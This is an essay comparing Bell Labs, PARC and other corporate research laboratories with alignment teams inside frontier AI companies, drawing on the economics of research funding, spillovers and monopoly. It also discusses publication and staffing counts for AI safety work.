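# Bell Labs and other corporate research laboratories as comparisons for alignment research inside AI companies

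## The question and the laboratories it draws on

An industrial research laboratory is a research organisation that a company owns and funds but keeps somewhat separate from the divisions that make and sell its products. Chemical and electrical firms in Germany and the United States built the first ones in the decades around 1900. By the mid-twentieth century, a few corporate laboratories did science that rivalled that of the best universities. The most famous is Bell Telephone Laboratories, or Bell Labs, which belonged to the American telephone monopoly. Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, or PARC, where much of modern personal computing took shape, is probably the next best known.

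Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Much of it takes place inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A team there can study a model before anyone outside the company sees it. But the team depends on the company for salaries and compute (the computing capacity to train, study and run models), and the company makes its money from the models the team studies.

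Alignment teams inside frontier AI developers are about ten years old at most. Bell Labs and its peers left a record of many decades, long enough to see what happened when their funding, managers or markets changed. The question is what made industrial laboratories productive or unproductive, and whether the same conditions hold for alignment teams.

Alignment is part of AI safety, a field that also covers deliberate misuse of AI systems, and most counts of papers and people are for AI safety as a whole. Alignment research also overlaps with ordinary product work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to give answers like the ones they prefer. The technique came out of alignment research and became a standard step in making chatbots useful. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*,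 credit applied alignment work with helping to make Anthropic's and OpenAI's products prominent. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that an inspector would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research (work that makes models more powerful), and that legitimate safety research can also advance capability.

Economists also sort research by how close it is to practical use. Basic research is done to understand how something works, without a particular application in mind. Applied research is done to gain new knowledge for a definite practical aim, and development uses existing knowledge to build or improve a product. *What Made Bell Labs Great*, a history in Invention & Technology, describes examples of all three at Bell Labs. Clinton Davisson, a physicist there, showed in 1927 that electrons can behave as waves.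 This was basic research, although it grew out of an assignment on vacuum tubes prompted by a patent dispute. Russell Ohl did applied research when he tested more than a hundred crystalline materials in search of better components for microwave radio and radar. Turning the first fragile transistor into a part that factories could mass-produce was development. In alignment, studying how a neural network represents a concept is basic research, devising a new test for whether a model is deceiving its user is applied research, and building that test into the system that monitors a released model is development.

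### Bell Labs, PARC and their peers

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) set up Bell Labs in 1925 and owned it jointly with Western Electric, its manufacturing subsidiary. AT&T had funded work on voice transmission since the 1880s, and in 1903 it announced that it would defend its position through better science and technology instead of patent lawsuits. Bell Labs kept to telecommunications, but its parent's size and near-monopoly let it explore that field very widely. Its staff built the first transistor in 1947. Claude Shannon founded information theory there, and later colleagues wrote the Unix operating system and the programming language C. When an antitrust settlement broke up the telephone system in 1984, Bell Labs had about 22,000 employees, most of them in development.

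Xerox, which dominated the market for office copiers, opened PARC in California in 1970, across the country from its headquarters and copier engineers. Xerox's executives expected computers to change office work and wanted the company to have a place in whatever replaced paper. PARC was far smaller than Bell Labs, with a few hundred people at its height, and did most of its best-known work in its first ten years or so. Its researchers developed the graphical user interface, in which a user points at windows and icons instead of typing commands, as well as the laser printer and Ethernet, a method of linking computers. Xerox earned a great deal from some of this work and let other companies profit from much of the rest.

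General Electric, DuPont and IBM are also useful cases. None of them was a regulated monopoly like AT&T, so their histories help distinguish what industrial research needs in general from what only a telephone monopoly could offer. Irving Langmuir did his Nobel Prize-winning work on surface chemistry at General Electric. Wallace Carothers created nylon at DuPont. In the 1960s, according to Quartz, DuPont's scientists published more papers in American Chemical Society journals than MIT and Caltech combined. IBM supported fundamental science at several sites, including its Almaden Research Center in California.

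These laboratories are all familiar today because they succeeded, which makes them a poor sample. Hundreds of companies ran research laboratories in the same decades, but hardly anyone writes books about the ones that produced little. Suppose nine out of ten famous laboratories had rich parent companies and gave their scientists a lot of freedom. That would not show that money or freedom leads to discoveries if nine out of ten forgotten laboratories had the same advantages. A fair test would have to include laboratories that had money and freedom but failed, and others that lacked them but did well.

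This problem recurs throughout the literature on Bell Labs. Invention & Technology remarks that the laboratory "can be cited in support of virtually any point one cares to make", whether for open-ended inquiry or research with a mission, for strong leadership or light management. The journalist Jon Gertner's history of the laboratory, reviewed in Physics World's *What made Bell Labs special?* (2012), concludes that a rich exchange of ideas does more for large advances than competition does. That may be true, but a single celebrated laboratory cannot establish it. The history of Bell Labs also contradicts the simplest explanation of its success, that it had a near-monopoly's money. It already had that money by 1930 but did not stand out among the leading industrial laboratories, so the money may have been necessary for its later success but was clearly not sufficient.

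The fame of a few laboratories matters because executives now use them as models. Quartz lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos and the Trump administration among those who want to recreate Bell Labs, mostly for scientific discovery with the help of AI. Studies of large samples of firms are better guides than the reputations of famous laboratories because they include forgotten firms. The history of one laboratory before and after a change in its circumstances, such as Bell Labs before and after 1984, is also a better guide.

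### Three patterns an alignment team might follow

Companies have organised research in several ways, and an alignment team may resemble one of the others more closely than it resembles Bell Labs. In a laboratory like Bell Labs, the company funds research in a broad field from its general budget and leaves much of the choice of problems to scientists and to managers who were once scientists. In a product-driven group, the next product determines the research problems, deadlines and budget. A hazard laboratory studies harm done by the company's own products, either in-house or at an outside institution the company pays, as tobacco and asbestos manufacturers did in the twentieth century.

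A company can call any group a research laboratory, so the same people could fit any of these descriptions on paper. The table lists signs an outsider could look for. The signs describe typical cases, and real groups will often show a mixture.

| Sign | Laboratory of the Bell kind | Product-driven group | Hazard laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the problems | Researchers and research managers, within a broad field | Product managers, from the needs of the next release | Executives and lawyers, in response to accidents, lawsuits or regulators |
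| How long projects may run | Years, with no product in sight | Until the next release | As long as the harm is in dispute |
| Whether the budget survives a bad year | Usually, because the money comes from the company's general budget | Only if the product still sells | It follows the legal and political threat more than sales |
| Who receives the results | Other scientists, through journals, and the company's engineers | The product team | Executives and lawyers first, and outsiders if the company agrees |
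| What happens to unwelcome findings | Researchers publish most of them, since few threaten the company | The product team fixes the fault or releases the product anyway | The company changes the product, or else delays, disputes or hides the finding |

For alignment teams, the budget sign should include compute, which can matter as much as money. Gan describes a frontier developer as dividing one stock of chips among customers, capability research and safety research, and quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool". If customers want more capacity, or a large training run falls behind schedule, a safety team can therefore lose the chips it uses for experiments, even in an excellent year for the company. The team may keep all its staff, so the loss would not show up in staff numbers alone.

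One company may also have teams that follow different patterns. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a non-profit's graded comparison of nine AI companies, asked developers about their technical safety teams and told them to distinguish immediate product safety from forward-looking or fundamental research. The Chinese developer Z.ai described a Safety Center that works on safety classifiers and on preventing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. By that description, the group is product-driven. OpenAI listed work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Interpretability looks closer to the work of Bell Labs, and the evaluations look closer to that of a hazard laboratory, because they test what harm the company's own model could do. A team's name does not settle which pattern it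 follows, since an interpretability group that has to deliver a tool for every release is product-driven.

How a company treats unwelcome findings is the hardest sign to read from outside. It is real evidence of freedom when researchers publish a damaging result about their own company's model. If no such papers appear, there may have been nothing damaging to find, nobody may have looked, or the company may have withheld the result.

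### How much alignment research companies do

The comparison with corporate laboratories would matter less if most alignment research took place outside companies, and published papers suggest that a good deal of it does. Strauss and colleagues identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025. They divided credit for each paper by authorship, so a company with two of a paper's four authors received credit for half a paper. On that basis, companies produced 255 papers and universities 438, which gives companies about 37 percent of the combined total. Without this adjustment, the figures are 383 and 795.

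These numbers cover only five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They exclude nonprofit research groups, government institutes, all other universities and the Chinese developers. "Safety and reliability" is also much broader than alignment. Strauss and colleagues used eight categories, including privacy and security, ethics and bias, and policy, and had a language model sort the papers by title and abstract. They think the sample probably understates the companies' impact because they did not collect papers by hand from Meta's website.

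Unpublished work is a larger gap. Strauss and colleagues found signs of a general fall in published generative AI research between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind, and cite reporting that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. A list of papers also omits unpublished internal studies of a model's faults, even those that lead to large changes in the model.

Although companies publish fewer of the papers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities. Company papers are thus more influential, at least among researchers who cite one another. Companies also seem to play a larger part in safety research than in AI research as a whole. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) counted 33,061 AI preprints from 2024, of which 15,027 had only academic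 authors, 1,902 had only industry authors, 6,412 were mixed and the rest were unresolved. Some of the contrast arises because Strauss and colleagues chose leading companies and compared them with only six universities.

A newer count by the Future of Life Institute covers only companies. It includes technical papers published from 2023 to the end of May 2026 that are relevant to extreme risks, but leaves out work on capabilities and on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The institute counted 46 papers from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, 9 from Meta, 4 from Alibaba Cloud, and none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. The first three companies account for 114 of the 127 papers, so "alignment research inside AI companies" means, for most purposes, research at those three.

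Estimates of staff vary far more than counts of papers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, including 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. These four companies together employed 90 of them, or 15 percent. The largest employer on the list was a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50. The analysis drew on team pages, LinkedIn and published output, and called its final numbers intuitive guesses. Readers familiar with the companies objected that the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were too low.

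The Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, March 2026) said that the people responsible for making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the count as roughly 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with about 200 at OpenAI alone. Hiring is unlikely to explain a rise from 15 to 200 at OpenAI in about a year, so the two counts must define "safety researcher" differently. Olson's probably includes many people who work on product safeguards. If her figure replaces the 2025 numbers for the same companies and nothing else changes, the corporate share of the field rises from 15 percent to about 42 percent. The companies could settle the question, but when the Future of Life Institute asked how many technical staff were on their safety teams,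 only Z.ai gave a number, "10+".

Outsiders also cannot work out how much of a company's research concerns safety. In *How much of AI labs research is safety*, Finke had a language model classify the titles of 378 blog posts and papers from three companies up to 2025, and found that the safety share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. Commenters noted that the count had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog. They also raised the more basic problem that frontier developers publish very little of the work that makes their main models more capable, so the total amount of research is unknown and the safety share cannot be calculated.

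On this evidence, companies do not produce most of the published research on AI safety, and they probably do not employ most of the people who work on it. Their position is strongest in research that requires the newest models. Anthropic reserves deeper access to its models for what it calls "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships", and OpenAI reserves it for outside assessors it trusts. University researchers can study the internals of models that developers release for download. But nearly everyone able to do alignment research on the strongest unreleased systems either works for the developer or has its permission.

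## Why a company pays for research that others can use

Alignment research on the strongest unreleased models needs a developer's permission, so how much gets done depends on what developers choose to pay for. Since the 1950s, economists have studied the general problem that a company pays the whole cost of its research, while rivals, universities and companies in other industries may be able to use the result for free. Capture is the share of a result's total value that goes to the company that paid for it, and a spillover is the value that goes to anyone else.

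### Why companies fund too little research

The economist Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that private companies would spend too little on basic research. Kenneth Arrow extended the argument to all kinds of invention in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which treated research as the production of information. Information is hard to sell because a buyer cannot judge what a finding is worth before seeing it, and has no need to pay afterwards. It also costs almost nothing to copy, so society gains most when everyone can use it free, but nobody profits from producing it at that price.

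Patents solve only part of the problem. In Arrow's example, an inventor discovers that a certain metal resists high heat. A patent might let the discoverer charge people who use the metal for that purpose. But the discovery may also lead another inventor to test chemically related metals, and no workable patent law would let the discoverer charge for that. The problem is most severe for basic research, because its results are used mainly in other people's research. Arrow thought a company was likely to profit from such results only if it kept others from using them, which would slow research everywhere else.

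Risk adds to the shortfall because nobody can know in advance what a research project will yield, and an insurer that covered the cost of failure would weaken the researchers' reasons to succeed. A large company can insure itself by running many projects, each small relative to its revenue, though Arrow considered this an imperfect solution. A wide range of products also helps. Nelson's 1959 example was DuPont, where Wallace Carothers began exploring long-chain molecules without a particular product in mind. The company believed that any breakthrough in this new field would probably be worth something to it.

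Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, stood by most of what he had written, but his study of the transistor had led him to reject his early assumption that basic researchers pay little attention to practical uses. William Shockley's team at Bell Labs had built an amplifier that worked, though not in the way they had predicted, and the puzzle led Shockley to a new theory of semiconductors. A company is more likely to be able to use basic research that starts from a puzzle in its own technology.

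### Monopolists, newcomers and large firms

Arrow also compared what a monopolist and an independent inventor would gain from the same invention. Suppose a monopolist earns a profit of P from its present product and would earn P′ from a far better one. Its gain is only P′ − P, because the new product replaces the old. An inventor who has no existing product and can license the invention to a competitive industry gains the full P′.

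The same holds for small improvements. Suppose customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p dollars, and an invention cuts the cost of a unit from $60 to $50. A competitive industry sells 40 units at $60, so an inventor can charge it a royalty of almost $10 a unit and earn about $400. A monopolist would sell 20 units at $80 before the invention and 25 units at $75 after it, so its profit would rise by $225, from $400 to $625.

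Arrow assumed a monopolist that does not fear new entrants. He considered a firm with a temporary lead, which others can challenge, closer to a competitive firm, and this description fits frontier developers better. The replacement problem may still affect them, because a developer that earns a great deal from one way of building models has less reason than a newcomer to fund a safer design that would make that method obsolete.

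The economist Joseph Schumpeter had earlier argued the opposite, in favour of large firms. If rivals could copy every new product at once, its price would fall to the cost of production and nobody would recover the cost of developing it. Schumpeter concluded that progress requires some departure from perfect competition, and observed that the most conspicuous progress came from large firms. Winter (2006), in *The Logic of Appropriability*, points out that copying is never instant in practice. Even a short lead lets an inventor sell above cost for a while, so competitive markets can support some research, though how much and what kind are empirical questions.

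The early history of American corporate laboratories fits Schumpeter's account fairly well. Using data from the 1920s and 1930s, *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues) finds that companies turned to research when they needed science in which American universities were weak, especially if the companies were large and had few competitors. DuPont had ample resources to turn polymer chemistry into products such as nylon, and *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora and Belenzon, 2023) notes that it also faced little competition. This evidence doesn't refute Arrow, who compared the two inventors without considering differences in how much of an invention's value each could capture. He allowed that a monopolist might capture more, and these companies seem to have had that advantage.

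### What the company gets in return

One reason for a company to pay for research is to be the first to use it. In *First-mover Advantage and the Private Value of Public Science*, Arora, Belenzon and Dionisi (2021) estimated the value of patents from stock-market returns. Patents that cited scientific papers were worth only about 3 percent more to their owners than other patents, although later inventors cited them considerably more often. Science was worth less to a company in fields where many other firms held patents, but being the first to use a paper halved that reduction. First users also obtained broader patents, and companies that published their own research were more likely to be first.

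The biotechnology company Amgen, for example, followed the work of Eugene Goldwasser, a University of Chicago professor who had purified a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, and became the first company to make the hormone by genetic engineering. Amgen has since sold more than $50 billion worth of it, according to *Why Companies Should Prioritize Science*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business. Ashish Arora, one of the economists behind the patent study, sees a similar advantage in AI, where early researchers secured large datasets and computing power before the science became public.

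A company also needs its own scientists to understand what outsiders discover. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called this ability absorptive capacity. A later article by Aghion and Jaravel says that a firm can exploit its competitors' knowledge "only through its own R&D". More research by rivals can therefore give a company a reason to do more itself. In the 1910s, DuPont repeatedly failed to make rayon from British patents because it lacked the knowledge to understand and apply them, and it eventually had to form a joint venture with a British manufacturer (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019, in a longer paper also called *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*). Similarly, an AI company without alignment researchers could read a published method for detecting deception and still not know whether it would work on its own models.

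In a 1990 article, Nathan Rosenberg called company-funded basic research "a ticket of admission to an information network". He thought the best way for a company to keep up with a scientific community was to take part in it. AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, a summary of the article, adds that some companies stumble on basic findings during applied work, and some do research to convince a government buyer of their competence. *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, by Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, notes that research can also reassure investors and customers, and that permission to publish can attract better scientists. AI companies compete for researchers and for customers' trust, so both of these motives plausibly apply to alignment work.

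David Teece, an economist who studied business strategy, added that an invention rarely earns money by itself. It needs manufacturing, marketing, after-sales service or other parts of a larger system, which he called complementary assets. His *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of a 1986 article, describes the case of EMI, a British electronics and record company. EMI developed the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body, and introduced it in the United States in 1973. Within six years it had lost the lead to later entrants, and by the eighth year had left the business. Teece argued that when competitors can easily copy an invention, success depends increasingly on access to complementary assets.

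Anyone can copy a published alignment method, but it may have little commercial value without a frontier model, a lot of compute and many users. A university or small start-up is therefore unlikely to take much of that value from the developer that paid for the work. Another frontier developer could, because it has the same kinds of assets.

### How companies respond when rivals use their science

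Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, tested whether companies do less research when it helps their rivals. They collected data on 3,807 American listed manufacturers between 1980 and 2015, including about 800,000 scientific papers by the companies' employees and 1.3 million patents. They counted a company's citations of its own papers in its patents as internal use. When another company's patent cited a paper, they gave the citation more weight the more the two companies' product lines overlapped. A survey of laboratory directors supported the measure, since directors at companies whose patents cited more corporate papers rated other firms' findings as more important to their projects.

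The three economists then compared each company with itself over time, adjusting for its research spending and patents. When a company's own patents cited its research 10 percent more, it tended to publish about 0.7 percent more papers a year, and when rivals cited its research 10 percent more, it tended to publish about 0.8 percent fewer. Its stock-market value relative to its assets also rose with the company's own use of its research and fell with use by rivals.

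This comparison could understate the harm from spillovers. If a field suddenly became promising, a company and its rivals would all do more research in it, and the rivals would cite the company more. To correct for this, Arora and colleagues used research tax credits, which vary between American states and change how much rivals invent for reasons unrelated to the promise of the science. They then estimated that ten percent more rival citations reduced the number of papers a company published by about 1.5 percent, a larger fall than in the uncorrected comparison. For the average company, one internal citation more than offset one rival citation. It took about 0.64 of an internal citation to offset the effect of a rival citation on the number of papers, and 0.63 to offset its effect on market value.

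Arora and colleagues do not claim that these relationships are causal, and the tax credits do not correct the estimate for internal use, which may be too high. Companies did more research when their more influential patents cited their own papers, or when their patents cited recent ones, but citations of older papers had no such link. Much outside use was probably harmless. Among companies with at least one cited paper, other firms' patents cited a company's papers an average of 8.6 times a year, compared with 3.9 for its own patents. Weighting the outside citations by overlap in product lines reduced the 8.6 to 3.1.

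Companies' incentive to fund research weakened between 1990 and 2015. In 1990, patents were as likely to cite their owner's science as a rival's, but by 2015 they were twice as likely to cite a rival's, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021). In the final version of the study, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) add that companies are likely to spend a smaller share of their R&D budgets on research as they become more sensitive to rivals using it.

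For AI companies, the direction of these results is more useful than their size, because the sample consists of manufacturers and a developer can train its model with a rival's published safety method without filing a patent that cites it. The results still suggest that developers will pay more readily for alignment work that their own engineers use, and less readily for work that mostly helps direct competitors.

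### A simple funding rule

Winter boils the theory down to one condition: a company will make an invention if its share of the benefit exceeds the cost. Alignment research needs another term, because much of its value to a company may lie in trouble avoided. A company interested only in profit should fund a project if

**aV + L > C**

V is the total value of the result to the company and others, excluding the company's own avoided losses, and a is the share of V that the company captures. L is those avoided losses, for example from lawsuits, lost customers or the withdrawal of a model. C is the cost, including what the company could have earned by selling the project's compute to customers. V, L and C are expected amounts in today's money, so they already allow for the chance of failure and the wait for results.

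The table applies the rule to three imaginary alignment results. All the numbers are invented, and the amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Result | V | a | aV | L | aV + L | C | Fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A training method that makes a model more useful | 400 | 25% | 100 | 5 | 105 | 40 | Yes |
| A test that prevents an embarrassing failure | 30 | 10% | 3 | 30 | 33 | 15 | Yes |
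| A way to supervise much more capable later systems | 2,000 | 0.5% | 10 | 2 | 12 | 30 | No |

The training method earns back its cost through sales, so the company would fund it even if it prevented no losses. Keeping the method secret might be more profitable. If secrecy raised the company's share to 60 percent but halved V to $200 million, the company would capture $120 million instead of $100 million. Winter warns that an inventor pursuing a larger share may choose a strategy that shrinks the total.

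The test for embarrassing failures depends almost entirely on L. If a failure would cost the company $200 million and the test cuts its probability from 20 percent to 5 percent, the expected saving is $30 million, twice the cost of the work. Some of that saving may be worth nothing to society, because an equally good rival might have gained the customers the company lost. A company can therefore have reason to spend more on avoiding embarrassment than the public gains from it.

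Spending $30 million on the supervision method would produce $2 billion in value, almost all of it for other people. The company would capture only 0.5 percent of that value, so it turns the project down. If it captured just over 1.4 percent, the project would pass. A tiny share of a very large benefit can therefore be enough to justify long-range research. But the $2 billion figure is a guess. Nelson came to believe that researchers often cannot even imagine the path their work will take, much less put a probability on it. If an executive thought the method was worth $500 million, the company would need to capture more than 5.6 percent for the project to pass.

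### Where the rule fails

The rule does not account for founders and researchers who want safe AI for its own sake, as some do. Arrow recognised that motives other than money had long supported research in universities and government. In the example, founders willing to give up $20 million of profit to have the supervision method would change the decision, since 12 + 20 is more than 30. Researchers who accept lower pay to work on it would reduce C instead. These motives affect the decision only while the people who hold them control the budget or are hard to replace.

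A legal duty can also lead a company to do research. If the law requires a certain test before release, the company has to run it or keep the model off the market, even if the test would fail the rule as a separate project.

A company may also lose little money by publishing some safety methods, because they may not help rivals win its customers. A method that stops a model from helping someone build a weapon, for instance, may have little effect on ordinary sales. Training from human feedback was different, because it made any adopter's chatbot more useful. A company that advertises its models as the safest, however, could lose that selling point when rivals catch up.

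An inventor sometimes gains when rivals use its work. An accident at one company may hurt all of them if customers or governments lose trust in AI generally. In another invented example, each of four developers has a 5 percent chance of a serious accident, and each accident would cost every developer $100 million. One of them could develop a method that prevents such accidents for $8 million. If it keeps the method to itself, it avoids an expected loss of only $5 million, and the project fails the rule. If it publishes the method and the other three adopt it, it avoids an expected loss of $20 million, and the project passes. L therefore depends on who else uses the result, and a company that counts only its own accidents will fund and share too little of this research. Even a company that calculates L correctly has a reason to hold back, since it would be better off if one of the other three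 paid the $8 million.

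## Where the money came from and how long it lasted

A company can judge a research project worthwhile and still abandon it halfway, because profits fall or new managers want the money elsewhere. Long-term research therefore needs funding that lasts as long as the research. Bell Labs had such funding for almost sixty years, until the break-up of the telephone system in 1984.

### How telephone customers paid for Bell Labs

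Bell Labs' money came from telephone bills. AT&T controlled most of the country's local telephone companies, and each paid it a percentage of revenue as a licence fee in return for patents, research, engineering and advice. AT&T spent part of the fees on research at Bell Labs. Western Electric, which made the system's equipment, paid Bell Labs to develop particular products and recovered the expense through the prices it charged the local companies. Regulators let the local companies recover the cost of both the fee and the equipment from customers. In *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, the historian Riordan (2010) says that a few pennies of every dollar spent on toll calls went to research and development at Bell Labs and Western Electric.

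In simplified form, regulators set telephone rates by the formula

**R = E + rB**

Regulators allowed a telephone company to collect enough revenue each year to cover its operating expenses and give investors a set return on the value of its lines and equipment. A company with expenses of $900 million, equipment worth $2 billion and an allowed return of 7.5 percent could collect $1,050 million, of which $150 million went to investors. If its licence fee rose by $10 million to pay for more research, it could collect $1,060 million, and investors would still receive $150 million. An unregulated company facing the same increase, and unable to raise its prices, would have only $140 million left for investors.

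Western Electric's development costs reached customers more slowly because they raised the price of equipment, which became part of the rate base, B, on which investors earned a return. In practice, regulation was looser than the formula, since regulators reviewed rates only occasionally and could reject costs they thought unreasonable. But in general customers paid for the research, and AT&T's shareholders risked little.

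Long projects were especially cheap for AT&T's shareholders because the company could recover research spending from customers at about the time it spent the money, even if the research led to nothing. An ordinary company that wants an 8 percent annual return and spends $10 million on research needs about $47 million back if it has to wait twenty years. Riordan argues that the steady income from customers let managers such as Mervin Kelly, the laboratory's president, support risky work that might not add to profits for decades.

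The same income paid for much more than science. Bell Labs employed 15,000 people in the late 1960s, about 1,200 of them with PhDs, according to Arora and Belenzon. Its famous basic research was a small part of a very large engineering organisation, and the engineering gave regulators and customers a visible reason to keep paying.

### Whether the monopoly helped or hindered

Riordan credits the regulated monopoly with making basic research affordable. In a reply, the historian Butler (2010) agrees that AT&T could justify basic research while it was a monopoly but not afterwards. But while writing a history of Western Electric, Butler and Stephen Adams found that the monopoly often delayed the use of the results. AT&T could hold back a disruptive invention until it had earned an adequate return on the equipment the invention would replace. In the 1950s, its products lasted about 20 years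 on average. People at the company told Butler and Adams that by 1996, after a decade of competition, this had shrunk to about six months.

Butler's account closely matches Arrow's argument that a monopolist gains less from a new product because it replaces an old one. The account also suggests that AT&T could afford the research partly because it could wait to introduce inventions. A company that can choose when to introduce an invention can recover the cost of both the old equipment and the new, while customers wait for the better service. Butler writes that after 1984 inventions reached the market much faster but were increasingly small improvements.

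A study of patents supports the view that AT&T's dominance had held others back. In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022), the economists Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer found that American patenting in telecommunications rose by roughly a fifth after the break-up, and that companies outside the old Bell System accounted for the increase. But patents are a poor measure of basic research, and their number could rise while work like Shannon's disappeared. The finding is also compatible with Butler's point about smaller improvements.

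AT&T's early history shows that a monopoly does not necessarily pay for research. In 1885, Alexander Graham Bell's patents still protected its forerunner, American Bell. T. D. Lockwood, the head of the company's patent department, wrote that year that keeping a staff of professional inventors "has never, is not now, and never will pay commercially". According to Arora and Belenzon, the department spent much of its effort evaluating outsiders' inventions, few of which the company bought. AT&T shifted its emphasis to internal research only in 1907, under a new president, Theodore Vail, after the original patents had expired and independent telephone companies had entered the business. Competition seems to have given AT&T a reason to start doing research, and its secure income later let it continue for decades.

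### Laboratories without a regulator's guarantee

General Electric, DuPont and IBM had no regulator that let them pass their research costs on to customers. They are still an imperfect test of whether research needs a monopoly, because Riordan counts General Electric and IBM among the companies with lucrative monopolies or near-monopolies on important goods. They do show what happens when a company has high profits but no guarantee of keeping them.

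General Electric started its laboratory to defend a profitable product. In the 1890s its control of electric lighting depended on Thomas Edison's carbon-filament bulb. German chemists then invented a better gas lamp and an electric lamp that was 50 percent more efficient and needed no vacuum. General Electric's rival Westinghouse bought the American rights to the electric lamp. General Electric's managers approved a research laboratory in 1900. William Coolidge soon developed a tungsten filament there that made bulbs last longer, and Irving Langmuir followed with a gas-filled bulb that became the industry standard. The laboratory had paid for itself within about fifteen years, which made it easier to defend Langmuir's more fundamental work.

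DuPont expanded its research in the late 1940s because nylon and the synthetic rubber neoprene had convinced its managers that fundamental research was profitable, and because antitrust investigations had made it riskier to grow by acquiring technology from others. By the early 1980s it employed about 6,000 people in its laboratories and spent more than $1 billion a year on research and development, out of sales of about $30 billion. According to a history of the company cited by Arora and Belenzon, research spending had grown ten-thousandfold since the early 1900s and sales a thousandfold, so research and development had become about ten times as large a share of sales.

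Patents gave drug companies temporary monopolies. At Merck, Roy Vagelos, the new head of research, gave priority to a group trying to block an enzyme the body uses to make cholesterol, although many colleagues preferred a drug candidate already in trials. The group found its compound in 1978, Merck patented it in 1979, and regulators approved it in 1987. Merck's annual sales rose from $218 million in 1960 to $6.6 billion in 1989. A company can evidently wait nine years for a product if a patent will protect the product's sales afterwards and the company has other drugs to sell in the meantime.

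Government money supported many of these laboratories too. Riordan attributes the flourishing of industrial research in the 1950s and 1960s partly to the Cold War and ample military funding. AT&T, IBM and other companies that researched lasers worked in a field with substantial defence funding. Monopoly profit alone does not explain how well industrial research did in this period, because governments were also unusually generous.

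### How the money ended

The 1984 settlement separated the local telephone companies from AT&T, which kept Bell Labs, Western Electric and the long-distance business. The licence fees ended, and AT&T had to compete for long-distance customers with companies such as MCI. Bell Labs' managers tried to protect basic research, but according to Riordan they found it increasingly hard to justify work that would not affect profits within several years. In 1996 AT&T put most of the laboratory into a new equipment company, Lucent Technologies. Butler writes that Lucent could turn inventions into products at once but lacked the funds to keep research at its old level.

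Other companies also pulled back from this kind of research, though no court forced them to. IBM redirected its research towards commercial applications in the mid-1990s. Xerox made PARC a separate company in 2002. DuPont's scientists published less and less from the 1990s, and in 2016 the company closed the central laboratory it had founded in 1903.

These cases were part of a national trend. Research, both basic and applied, fell from about 30 percent of American companies' research and development spending in 1985 to less than 20 percent in 2015, mostly because development spending grew. Research spending rose during the 1980s and then barely grew between 1990 and 2010. If research spending stays at 30 units while development spending grows from 70 to 120, research falls from 30 percent of the total to 20 percent.

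Publications give clearer evidence that individual firms withdrew from science. Between 1980 and 2006, the number of scientific papers per firm among listed American companies that did research and development fell by 20 percent a decade, and by more than 30 percent in the most influential journals. Fortune 500 companies' share of the annual R&D 100 awards for new technology also fell, from 41 percent in 1971 to 6 percent in 2006.

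Arora and Belenzon suggest several causes of the decline. The break-up of AT&T cannot be the main one, since papers per firm were falling from 1980, before the break-up, and in industries it did not affect. Competition more generally is a stronger candidate, since companies tended to publish less when rivals made more use of their science, and rivals were increasingly doing so.

Shorter product lives would have a similar effect. A finding that adds $10 million a year to profits is worth $200 million if the product lasts 20 years and $5 million if it lasts six months, unless the company can use the finding again in the next product. Butler's figures for AT&T suggest a change of about this size. However, they rest partly on what people at the company remembered, and telecommunications equipment changed faster than nylon or steel.

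Investors also became more demanding, according to Arora and Belenzon. Their most striking evidence comes from Ralph Gomory, a former research director at IBM, who told them that the company had played down the scanning tunnelling microscope, which won two of its scientists a Nobel Prize in 1986, because it feared the news would lower its share price. His recollection shows that some managers expected shareholders to regard basic science as waste, though one executive's account cannot establish a national trend.

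In constant dollars, federal funding for university research rose from about $420 million in the mid-1930s to more than $2 billion in 1960 and $8.5 billion in 1985. Corporate laboratories also grew for much of that time, and they hired the universities' graduates and used their research. University research probably became a substitute for corporate research only when start-ups and university licensing offices made outside inventions easier to buy, and when competition gave companies a reason to save money.

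Two other explanations for the decline are weaker. The first is that research is difficult to manage, because projects are long and few of their milestones mean anything to non-experts. That was as true in 1955 as in 1995, so it can explain why research was vulnerable but not why it declined when it did. The second is that science became less useful, but its public benefit seems to have held up while the private return fell. Patents continued to cite scientific papers, and if anything cited newer ones, while stock prices and the prices paid for acquired firms implied that a company's own scientific ability had lost value.

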